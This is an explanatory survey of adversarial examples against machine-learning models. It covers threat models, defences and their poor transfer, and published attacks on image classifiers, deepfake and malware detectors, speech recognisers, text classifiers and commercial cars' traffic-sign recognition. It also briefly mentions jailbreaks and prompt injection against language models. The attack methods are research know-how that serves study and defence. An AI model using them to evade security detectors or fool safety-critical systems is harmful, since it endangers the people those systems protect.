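# Adversarial robustness across deep-learning applications, and why defences rarely carry over from one to another

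## What is an adversarial input, and when does a defence transfer?

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration can be tiny; adding the right faint pattern to a photograph will make an image classifier label it an ostrich, although a person comparing the two versions sees no difference. Researchers have made such inputs for speech recognisers, text classifiers, malware scanners and many other systems. Most of these systems now use deep neural networks, which are models made of many layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the units' settings, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples.

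Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to adversarial inputs, and a defence is any method meant to increase it. Robustness matters for security because spammers and malware authors gain when a filter errs. It also matters where nobody is attacking, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. If a system fails once in a billion trials, ordinary testing with a million random trials has less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst input may find it.

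### The definition and the budget

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as the brightness values of an image, and gives each possible label $c$ a probability $p(c \mid x)$. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. Write $c^*$ for the correct label. In the form that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

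$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon .$$

The first condition makes the answer wrong. The second keeps the change no larger than $\epsilon$ (epsilon), the perturbation budget.

The size of a change to an input is commonly measured in three ways. L-infinity is the largest change to any one number in the input, L2 is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, and L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Limits set in different measures permit quite different attacks. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, limits the change to each image, called the budget, to 8/255 in L-infinity (eight of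 the 255 brightness steps) or 0.5 in L2. An attack that shifts every number by the full 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attack that changes a single number by 0.5 just fits the L2 budget but is about 16 times the L-infinity budget.

### The threat model

A threat model describes an attacker more fully than a budget alone. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker on an image classifier may accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A malware author usually wants only one kind of error, a malicious program being classified as harmless.

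The perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker can change an input, is part of the attacker's capabilities. For images, the budget rests on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. For malware, the size of the change may not matter, but the program must still do its damage afterwards.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send queries and look at the answers. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Researchers mostly test defences against white-box attacks, partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle,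 a rule from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows the method and keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the other reason: white-box access allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

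The designers of a defence claim robustness only under the threat model they state. If they claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, and someone fools the model with L-infinity changes below 0.1, Carlini and colleagues regard the attack as useful research but not as a break, because nobody had claimed protection against it. A defence can therefore meet its stated claim and still give no protection against a slightly different attacker. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits on the size of a change match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum, because a model that fails against small measured changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

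### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. The two can differ greatly. Salvatore and colleagues examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

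The figure measured with the strongest attack tried is an upper bound on the true figure, which is the share of inputs for which no change within the budget succeeds. Computing the true figure exactly is in general intractable; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, testers run attacks and count every input that survives as robust, but a better attack might have succeeded on some of those inputs.

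The defended CIFAR-10 model in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the choice of attack matters. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%. Under attacks with the same perturbation budget, its accuracy was 56.1% when the attack took one step in the direction that most increases the model's error, 50.0% when it took seven smaller steps, and 45.8% when it took twenty.

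Croce and colleagues therefore score models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks in which each attack runs only on the inputs that survived the previous ones. But a fixed set cannot cover every defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Adaptive attacks matter most under gradient masking, where a model appears robust because the attacker's optimiser gets no useful signal, although harmful inputs still exist within the budget.

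### Four families of defence

Adversarial training puts attacked inputs, generated afresh as training goes on, into the training itself. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label, $S$ for the set of allowed changes, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from $y$. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The attacker solves the inner problem and the trainer the outer one. In one training step on CIFAR-10, the procedure takes a batch of images and moves each to a random point within the budget. Seven times over, it shifts every brightness value by two levels in whichever direction raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has strayed more than eight levels from the original. It then adjusts the weights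 to lower the loss on these altered images, with their correct labels. A result known as Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and an exactly solved inner problem. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss fell steadily in the experiments anyway. The price is slower training and some clean accuracy, since the same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training.

Purification cleans an input before passing it to an unchanged classifier. A typical purifier is a generative model trained on unaltered data. It replaces each image with a nearby one that it can generate or to which it assigns a high probability, which is meant to remove the attacker's pattern. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, both covered in the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), work roughly this way. One purifier could in principle protect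 many classifiers, but only on the kind of data it was trained on. Some purifiers run a small optimisation for every input, which makes them hard to test. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that do this from their leaderboard, because uncertified defences of this kind often hinder the usual attacks without adding much robustness.

A detector is a second model used to distinguish altered inputs from unaltered ones, so that the system can refuse to answer the altered ones. The system will also refuse some unaltered inputs, so Carlini and colleagues want designers to show how clean accuracy falls as the threshold for refusal tightens. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting an attack is about as hard as classifying correctly in spite of it.

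Certified defences come with a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the output. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large enough majority, and one can calculate how large an L2 change is guaranteed to leave the answer the same. A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. The lower bound is often well below the model's actual robustness, and smoothing certifies only some of the test inputs. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs generally cover a specific set of examples, whereas users want a guarantee for unseen inputs.

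### Origins in spam and malware filters

Adversarial attacks and defences are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, complain that newer papers date the field from 2014, when deep image classifiers drew attention to it. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied how to evade spam filters in 2004, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek soon followed. The filters were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, and a few careful changes to the wording got a message through without making it much harder to read. Spammers were already doing this by hand, misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the message inside an attached picture. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the pictures with random noise.

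In 2013 two groups independently turned this craft into an optimisation problem. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), one of the two studies, put online four years later, dealt with scanners for malicious PDF files. Each scanner computed a score from how often about 100 keywords appeared in a file's structure. Adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one tends to corrupt the file, so the attack could only increase the counts. It was limited by the number of keywords added, an L1 measure. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, a linear scanner missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. An attacker who knew the features and the type of model, but not its weights, did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the scanner itself.

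The neural networks in that study at first seemed much harder to evade because their scores were flat over large regions, which left the optimiser with no slope to follow. Once the researchers added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, the attack worked on the networks too. Their apparent robustness was due to gradient masking, though the study did not use that term. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments as the first to show that non-linear malware detectors can be evaded.

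The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), worked on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest L2 change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". They found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced a network's accuracy to zero.

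### Two meanings of "transfer"

Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether an input made to fool one network would cause errors in another. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of test images altered to fool the first, compared with 2.4% of images altered with random noise of similar size. When they made the alterations roughly 50% larger, it misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

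An attack transfers when an input made for one model also works on another. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that this often happens across different architectures. Transfer makes the substitute-model trick practical. It is also a good test for gradient masking, because an attacker who builds the input on another model doesn't need the defended model's gradients.

A defence transfers when the protection gained in one setting holds in a second. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) uses "transfer" in this sense, for robustness passed from one image classifier to another.

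Defences are harder to transfer than attacks. An attack transfers if a useful share of the altered inputs works on the second model, and a spammer would be satisfied if 43% of messages got through. A defence transfers fully only if no attack within the new threat model succeeds, and testing a few attacks can't establish that. It is more realistic to look for partial transfer, by comparing the defended model with an undefended one under equally strong attacks in the new setting.

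That setting can differ from the old one in four ways.

- The attack changes while the data and the task stay the same. The attacker may search harder within the same budget, or step outside it with a larger budget or another norm.
- The data change while the task stays the same, as when a classifier defended on one collection of photographs meets photographs of the same kinds of object from a different source. Such a difference between training data and later data is a distribution shift.
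- The domain changes, meaning the kind of input together with its task. Moving from photographs to PDF files alters what an attacker can do at all, since a valid change to the numbers in feature space must also correspond to a working file in problem space.
- The defence leaves the benchmark for deployment, where attackers have agreed to no budget. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers looked through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimiser involved.

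Whether a defence transfers also depends on whether one moves the trained model or only the method, which means training a new model in the new setting. The trained model can be tested unchanged when the attack changes, and usually when the data change. Across domains this often makes no sense, because a network built for 3,072 brightness values is not suited to 100 keyword counts.

The method may still transfer. The min-max objective is not specific to images, so one could define $S$ as "up to fifty added keywords" and train a PDF scanner on it. The inner search would need rebuilding, because a step of two brightness levels has no direct counterpart among keyword counts, which must be whole numbers and can only rise. Biggio and colleagues handled this by having the search choose the valid neighbouring point that best matched the gradient's direction. If the retrained scanner then withstood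 attacks, that would be evidence for the method in a second domain, but not evidence that the original image model protects against anything new. Similarly, if that image model failed under an unfamiliar attack, the method might still work when someone retrains with the new attack in $S$.

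## Which kinds of deep network have the weakness?

In 2013, the systems known to be vulnerable were spam filters, PDF scanners and image classifiers. Researchers have since made adversarial inputs for networks that transcribe speech, classify text, detect faked faces and answer questions about pictures. There are results from 2025 or 2026 for most of these applications. The changes an attacker may make vary considerably between domains, and the evidence for some domains is thin.

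### Image classifiers and deepfake detectors

An attacker on an image classifier may usually change every pixel slightly. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs to fool ResNet-50, a convolutional network (a design that passes small filters over an image). They changed each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 (an L-infinity budget of 16/255). A basic attack that takes ten small steps in the direction of higher loss fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images. The same altered images fooled a second convolutional network 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. The best of the newer attacks they list raised the transformer's figure to 46.3%.

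The 7.5% measures only how well an attack on a different network carries over to a transformer, so it doesn't show that transformers are nearly free of the weakness. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2023) also found a transformer hard to fool with images made using other models, but images made using the transformer fooled the other models more often than average.

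Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) attacked transformers directly in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* Deepfake detectors are classifiers that separate authentic pictures of faces from generated or manipulated ones. The researchers trained 60 of them, combining six network designs (three convolutional, three transformer) with two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They then tried to make each detector classify 2,000 manipulated images as authentic, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. One attack was a version of AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, optimises the change under small random rotations, shifts and noise, so that it does not depend on exact alignment.

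When the attacker had full access to the detector, the two attacks succeeded on 99.78% and 99.96% of the fakes that the detector had previously caught. Even the most resistant of the 60 detectors let through 89.66% under the weaker attack. Both families of network therefore have the weakness, at least in this task.

Transfer between detectors was much weaker. Averaged over all pairs, an image made to fool one detector fooled another 7.21% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT. Sharing a network design added about 22 percentage points to AutoAttack's success rate. For CW-EOT, shared pretraining and shared training data mattered more, adding about 21 and 19 points respectively.

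Mamede and colleagues argue that such averages make detectors look safer than they are, because an attacker can prepare many versions of an image. They counted a fake as successful if any version, made on any other detector with either attack, fooled the target. The success rate rose to 96.37%. It was still 64.48% after they excluded every source detector that shared the target's design or was trained on all of the manipulated images used to train the target. These are upper bounds, since an attacker who gets no response from the target cannot know which version to send. The detectors also varied in quality before any attack. On a mixture of manipulations, the chance that a detector ranked a random fake above a random authentic image averaged 75.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

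### Speech recognisers

A speech recogniser outputs a whole sentence, so an attacker can try to choose what it will "hear". Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did this to DeepSpeech, an open speech-to-text network, with full knowledge of its weights. For a recording $x$ and a target phrase $t$, their attack looks for an added sound $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \leq \tau .$$

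Here $\ell$ is the recogniser's training loss, computed as if $t$ were the correct transcript, and $c$ sets its weight in the attack. The last condition caps the loudness of the added sound relative to the recording. Each time the search succeeds, the attack lowers the cap $\tau$ and searches again, until it can't find a quieter solution.

The researchers took 100 recordings and picked ten wrong transcripts for each. They made DeepSpeech produce every one exactly by adding a sound that was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording. They compare this difference in volume to the gap between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe speech from clips of classical music, and transcribe nothing when someone was speaking.

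All of this worked on audio files fed straight to the network. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) report in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that the targeted attacks of the time failed when played through a loudspeaker, and that listeners could easily hear the alteration. They hid the alteration by placing the added sound where louder parts of the recording mask it. They also made progress on loudspeaker playback, with attacks that survive simulated room acoustics.

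Speech recognisers have improved greatly since DeepSpeech, but they still have the weakness. Their accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks on Whisper-small, a version of OpenAI's widely used open recogniser. Its error rate was 4.75% on unaltered English recordings and between 39.50% and 99.52% under attack. Five of the attacks alter the waveform directly. The sixth alters the features that another network extracts from the speech, then regenerates the recording from them. It raised Whisper-small's error rate to 75.43%, and the same recordings raised the error rate of the much bigger Whisper-large to 52.96%.

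Many organisations adapt a public speech recogniser to their own language or vocabulary and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this secrecy protects the adapted model from attack. They built their attacks using only the public model, sent no queries to the private one, and kept the noise at least 27 decibels below the speech. Across Polish, Portuguese and Arabic and four public models, the average error rate of the adapted models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. These attacks transferred far better than attacks between the average pair of deepfake detectors, presumably because an adapted model retains so much of the public model.

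### Text classifiers, web attacks and malware

Someone attacking a text classifier has to replace whole words or characters, because these can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and the result should still mean the same to a reader. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack called TextFooler. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones the classifier relies on, then replaces those with close synonyms of the same part of speech, most important first, until the label changes. On five collections of reviews and news articles, it cut the accuracy of BERT, a Google language model, from 86.0–97.8% to 6.6–19.3%.

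*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) replicated the general idea with more mixed results. It used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the ones closest to fooling the classifier. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5% on film reviews, but only from 95.1% to 73.2% on news articles. TextFooler had cut BERT's accuracy to 12.5% on the same news collection.

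The difference probably comes from how much each attack changed the text. TextFooler replaced 22% of the words in the news articles, and the altered articles scored 0.57 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the originals. The genetic algorithm replaced 12%, and its articles scored 0.88. Without an agreed limit on how much an attack may change the text, a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret.

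Some of these replacements also change what the text says. In examples from Singh and colleagues, one older attack they compare against changed "powerful" to "short" in a film review, and another moved a Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday. If a word swap makes a review less favourable, a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. Jin and colleagues report that human judges still classified a sample of their altered sentences correctly. But *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) mentions a competition in attacking misinformation classifiers where human reviewers found that word replacement often spoiled the meaning of a phrase.

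Przybyła and colleagues also object that TextFooler is impractical. It needed an average of 4,403 queries per article to attack a BERT fake-news detector, and a social media platform would block anyone who submitted that many posts. The researchers therefore allowed only 50 attempts per text. Their own attack uses a language model to rephrase each passage, splits the suggestions into small edits and tries combinations of them. It outperformed the older attacks under the same limit, especially on long articles.

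The evidence is weaker for detectors of network attacks. *WADBERT* (2026) presents a detector of malicious web requests and tests it against five word-substitution attacks. The detector's accuracy under attack ranged from 63.23% to 83.92%, and was lowest against the only attack that used its gradients. But the paper acknowledges that the edited requests may no longer be valid or harmful. Li and colleagues studied transformers with network intrusion and malware in mind, but they experimented only on photographs and left open whether their findings apply to those uses.

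The evidence of this weakness is stronger for malware detectors, starting with the PDF scanners of 2013. Some newer detectors convert a program's bytes into an image and classify that. *A Comprehensive Study of Cross-domain Adversarial Robustness and Attack Transferability* (Daidone, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) found these detectors highly susceptible. Changes made in the program file also fooled them after conversion, which matters more than fooling them with an altered image, because such an image may not correspond to any working program.

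### Models that combine pictures, sound and text

Vision-language models answer questions about an image in words. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, by altering only the image, and both lost accuracy. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially with larger attack budgets, so higher accuracy on unaltered images did not mean greater robustness. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the result may not hold for current ones.

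A model that takes in several kinds of input can fail when only one of them is attacked. In *SoundBreak* (2026), a model that takes in sound, pictures and text answered 95.6% of questions about a set of videos correctly. An attack that altered only the sound reduced this to 3.9%, even though the pictures and text were unchanged.

Game-playing networks also have the weakness, as attacks on Go programs have shown. Language models face jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which the attacker uses words and has no numerical limit on how much the input can change.

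| Input and system | What the attacker changed | Before the attack | Under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | Each pixel value, by up to 16/255 | not given | 99.6% of images misclassified | Wang, Ge and colleagues |
| Faces, 60 deepfake detectors | Each pixel value, by up to 8/255 | Only fakes that the detector caught | 99.78% and 99.96% pass as authentic | Mamede and colleagues |
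| Speech, Whisper-small | The waveform or features of the speech | 4.75% word errors | 39.50% to 99.52% word errors | Liao and colleagues |
| Speech, privately adapted models | Noise at least 27 dB below the speech | 16.4% word errors | 92.6% word errors | Nafez and colleagues |
| Film reviews, BERT | About 21% of the words | 84.2% accuracy | 19.5% accuracy | Singh and colleagues |
| News articles, BERT | About 12% of the words | 95.1% accuracy | 73.2% accuracy | Singh and colleagues |
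| Web requests | Words in the request | not given | 63.23% to 83.92% accuracy | *WADBERT* |
| Videos with questions | The sound only | 95.6% accuracy | 3.9% accuracy | *SoundBreak* |

In every one of these domains, researchers who attacked an unprotected network found inputs that made it fail. The rows cannot be read as a ranking, because the budgets, the measures and the attackers' knowledge all differ. Nor do they establish a common cause, since a speech recogniser and a classifier of film reviews could fail for unrelated reasons and a successful attack would look much the same. The practical risk is not necessarily equal either, because an attacker with the network's weights and unlimited attempts has a large advantage over someone who can post only 50 messages.

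### Models that are not deep, and people

Models other than deep networks also have the weakness. The linear spam filters of 2004 had it, and so did the PDF scanners of 2013 that used support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The attack on these scanners worked whether the boundary was straight or curved. Carlini and Wagner also describe evasion as practical against many types of model.

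Tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are harder to attack because they give an optimiser no slope to follow. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and a small change either flips an answer or has no effect. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, did without a slope by writing the trees as a set of constraints and having a solver find the smallest change that reversed the vote. On handwritten digits, both common types, random forests and boosted trees, proved extremely easy to evade, so the missing slope was another case of gradient masking.

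It is harder to say whether people have the weakness too. Most studies use them as the standard of comparison. In a second paper called *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), researchers overlaid recordings with a mask made from the speaker's own voice. Five speech recognisers failed on the result, while human transcribers could consistently pick out the words. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) added noise to short spoken commands and made a network mistake them for other commands of their choosing in 87% of attempts. They report that the noise left listeners' perception unchanged 89% of the time.

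Such results partly follow from how the experiments are designed. The researchers limit the change to a size too small to mislead people, and they optimise it against a network. Nobody has run the equivalent attack on a person, because nobody can compute a person's gradients.

Researchers can, however, test whether attacks transfer from networks to people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second. The volunteers made more errors than on unaltered photographs, in the direction the attack was designed to produce. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for instance,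 which looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel's brightness had changed by more than two of the 255 steps.

These are slight biases in forced choices. Nobody in the experiments mistook a clearly visible vase for a cat, whereas a network given a similarly altered image will often make that kind of mistake with high confidence. The weakness therefore extends well beyond deep learning to other trained classifiers, and people seem to share at most a mild form of it.

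### Laboratory attacks on commercial cars

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers ran themselves. Among attacks on commercial products, those involving traffic signs are the best studied. An attacker can put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera system fails to detect it (a hiding attack), or put up a poster that makes the system detect a sign where there is none (an appearing attack). *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. Other claims of success were based on tests of a single car model or on no commercial tests.

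Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from leading brands in the United States. They rebuilt the three published hiding attacks that had been shown to transfer between models in the physical world, and computed each on two public sign detectors. They printed the patterns, attached them to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs placed on the roof of a parking structure, and drove past at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, public detector, sign and car, each run three times.

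In 28 of the 30 cases, the attack failed every time. In the other two, both with stop signs and the same car, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. The two successes are surprising because one of those attacks had transferred between academic models less than 20% of the time, so the car was easier to fool than the laboratory models.

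As a likely reason for the failures, Wang and colleagues point to the cars' memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as though the sign were there. A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment of the approach, because a single glimpse is enough for the car to remember the sign. Suppose that there are $m$ such moments and that the attack succeeds at each with probability $x$. Then

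$$P(\text{hide a sign}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{make a sign appear}) = 1-(1-x)^m .$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%. Earlier papers averaged success over all camera frames and would have reported 50% for both. The researchers used this method to recalculate the success rates of the three hiding attacks, based on measured rates at each distance and an attacker with full access to the detector. One rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, another from 47.5% to 5.2%, and the third from 87.1% to 45.1%.

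The formula $x^m$ treats the moments as independent, so it underestimates the true rate for hiding a sign if an attack that works at 20 metres is likely to work at 15 as well. Memory also doesn't explain the results for the four cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled had it. Something else must have protected the car without memory, perhaps a detector that differs more from the public ones, but this could not be checked because the manufacturers' systems are closed.

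The sample is also small, with three runs per combination, all in one kind of light and at walking pace or slightly faster. The researchers could not keep the light constant for longer sessions, though earlier commercial tests had made only one attempt each. They tested the cars only against hiding attacks. By their formula, appearing attacks should be much easier, and they estimate that one published method would succeed 64.2% of the time against detectors the attacker has not seen. Whether a printed poster would make these four cars register a false stop sign remains untested.

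## Why would deep networks in general have it?

The speech recognisers, text classifiers and deepfake detectors that fail under attack do different jobs on different data, but each turns a list of numbers into a score, largely by multiplying and adding, and ordinary training rewards only correct answers on unaltered examples. Researchers have proposed many causes for the weakness but have not agreed on one. Four of them are the near-linear arithmetic of the networks, the training data, the geometry of high-dimensional space, and the set of inputs that a network assigns to each class, and more than one could be right.

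### Small changes that add up

The early guesses were that deep networks are too irregular, with odd pockets of error left by overfitting. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues the opposite, that they are too close to linear. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may move every number by at most $\epsilon$, the most damaging change $\eta$ moves each one by exactly $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With $n$ input numbers and weights $w_i$ of average absolute size $m$, the score then moves by

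$$w^{\top}\eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n .$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an attack that changes each by up to 8/255 can move the score by about 96 times the average absolute weight, although no single brightness value changes noticeably. Random noise of the same size moves the score much less because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights were equally large, random shifts of 8/255 up or down would typically move the score by only 1.7 times the average absolute weight. This fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that networks tolerate heavy noise but fail on far smaller adversarial changes.

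Deep networks are not linear overall, but many of their building blocks are linear over wide ranges, because this makes them easier to train. An attacker can therefore treat the network as linear around a given input and take a single step,

$$\eta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

which moves every input number by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, this raised the error rate of a shallow linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deep network to 89.4%. The deep network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%. The researchers also tried a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model whose units respond only near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%.

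The main difficulty with the linear explanation is that networks are not linear enough. If a network were exactly linear across the whole budget, one full step would be the best attack and smaller steps would gain nothing. The ten-step attack in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, but a single step within the same budget fooled it on only 49.2% of images. Many networks are exactly linear within each of many small regions of their input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its altered version crossed more of these regions than a path in a random direction, and concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation. That seems too strong, since a path can cross many regions without the network's slope changing much, and an attack that assumes linearity still works about half the time.

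The explanation also fits some domains better than others. Photographs and sound recordings consist of thousands of numbers, so tiny changes can add up. But attacks on PDF scanners and text classifiers add or replace only a limited number of words, so their success does not depend on thousands of tiny changes adding up.

### Useful patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the weakness to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

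$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after the attacker has made the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in S}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0 .$$

A feature that passes only the first test helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can manipulate it to cause errors. Ordinary training does not distinguish such features from those that pass both tests. It rewards the use of a faint pattern common in cat photographs as much as the use of the shape of the ears if both predict the label equally well.

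Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a relabelling experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, say of a dog, they picked a class at random, say "cat".
3. They altered the image slightly so that the network classified it as a cat. A person would still see a dog.
4. They labelled the altered image "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
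6. They tested the new network on unaltered images with the correct labels.

Most labels in the new training set look wrong to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for random guessing. The alterations must have contained patterns that real cats also have. In a harsher version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people see would have been systematically wrong on the test images. The new network still classified 43.7% correctly. This is good evidence because the researchers changed the data themselves rather than just observing a correlation.

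They also ran the reverse experiment, building training images that mainly contained features used by an adversarially trained network, then training a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was fairly robust, which suggested that removing brittle features from the data could replace adversarial training. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, their new network had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained brittle features.

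Crawford and colleagues also argue that some attacks use no such features. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting points. An attack that adds a real pattern from the data should affect the copies too. If an altered image affects only the attacked network, they call it an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploits a blind spot in that network's particular weights. On CIFAR-10, many of the successful attacks with very small budgets were bugs, while larger budgets mostly produced images that also affected the copies.

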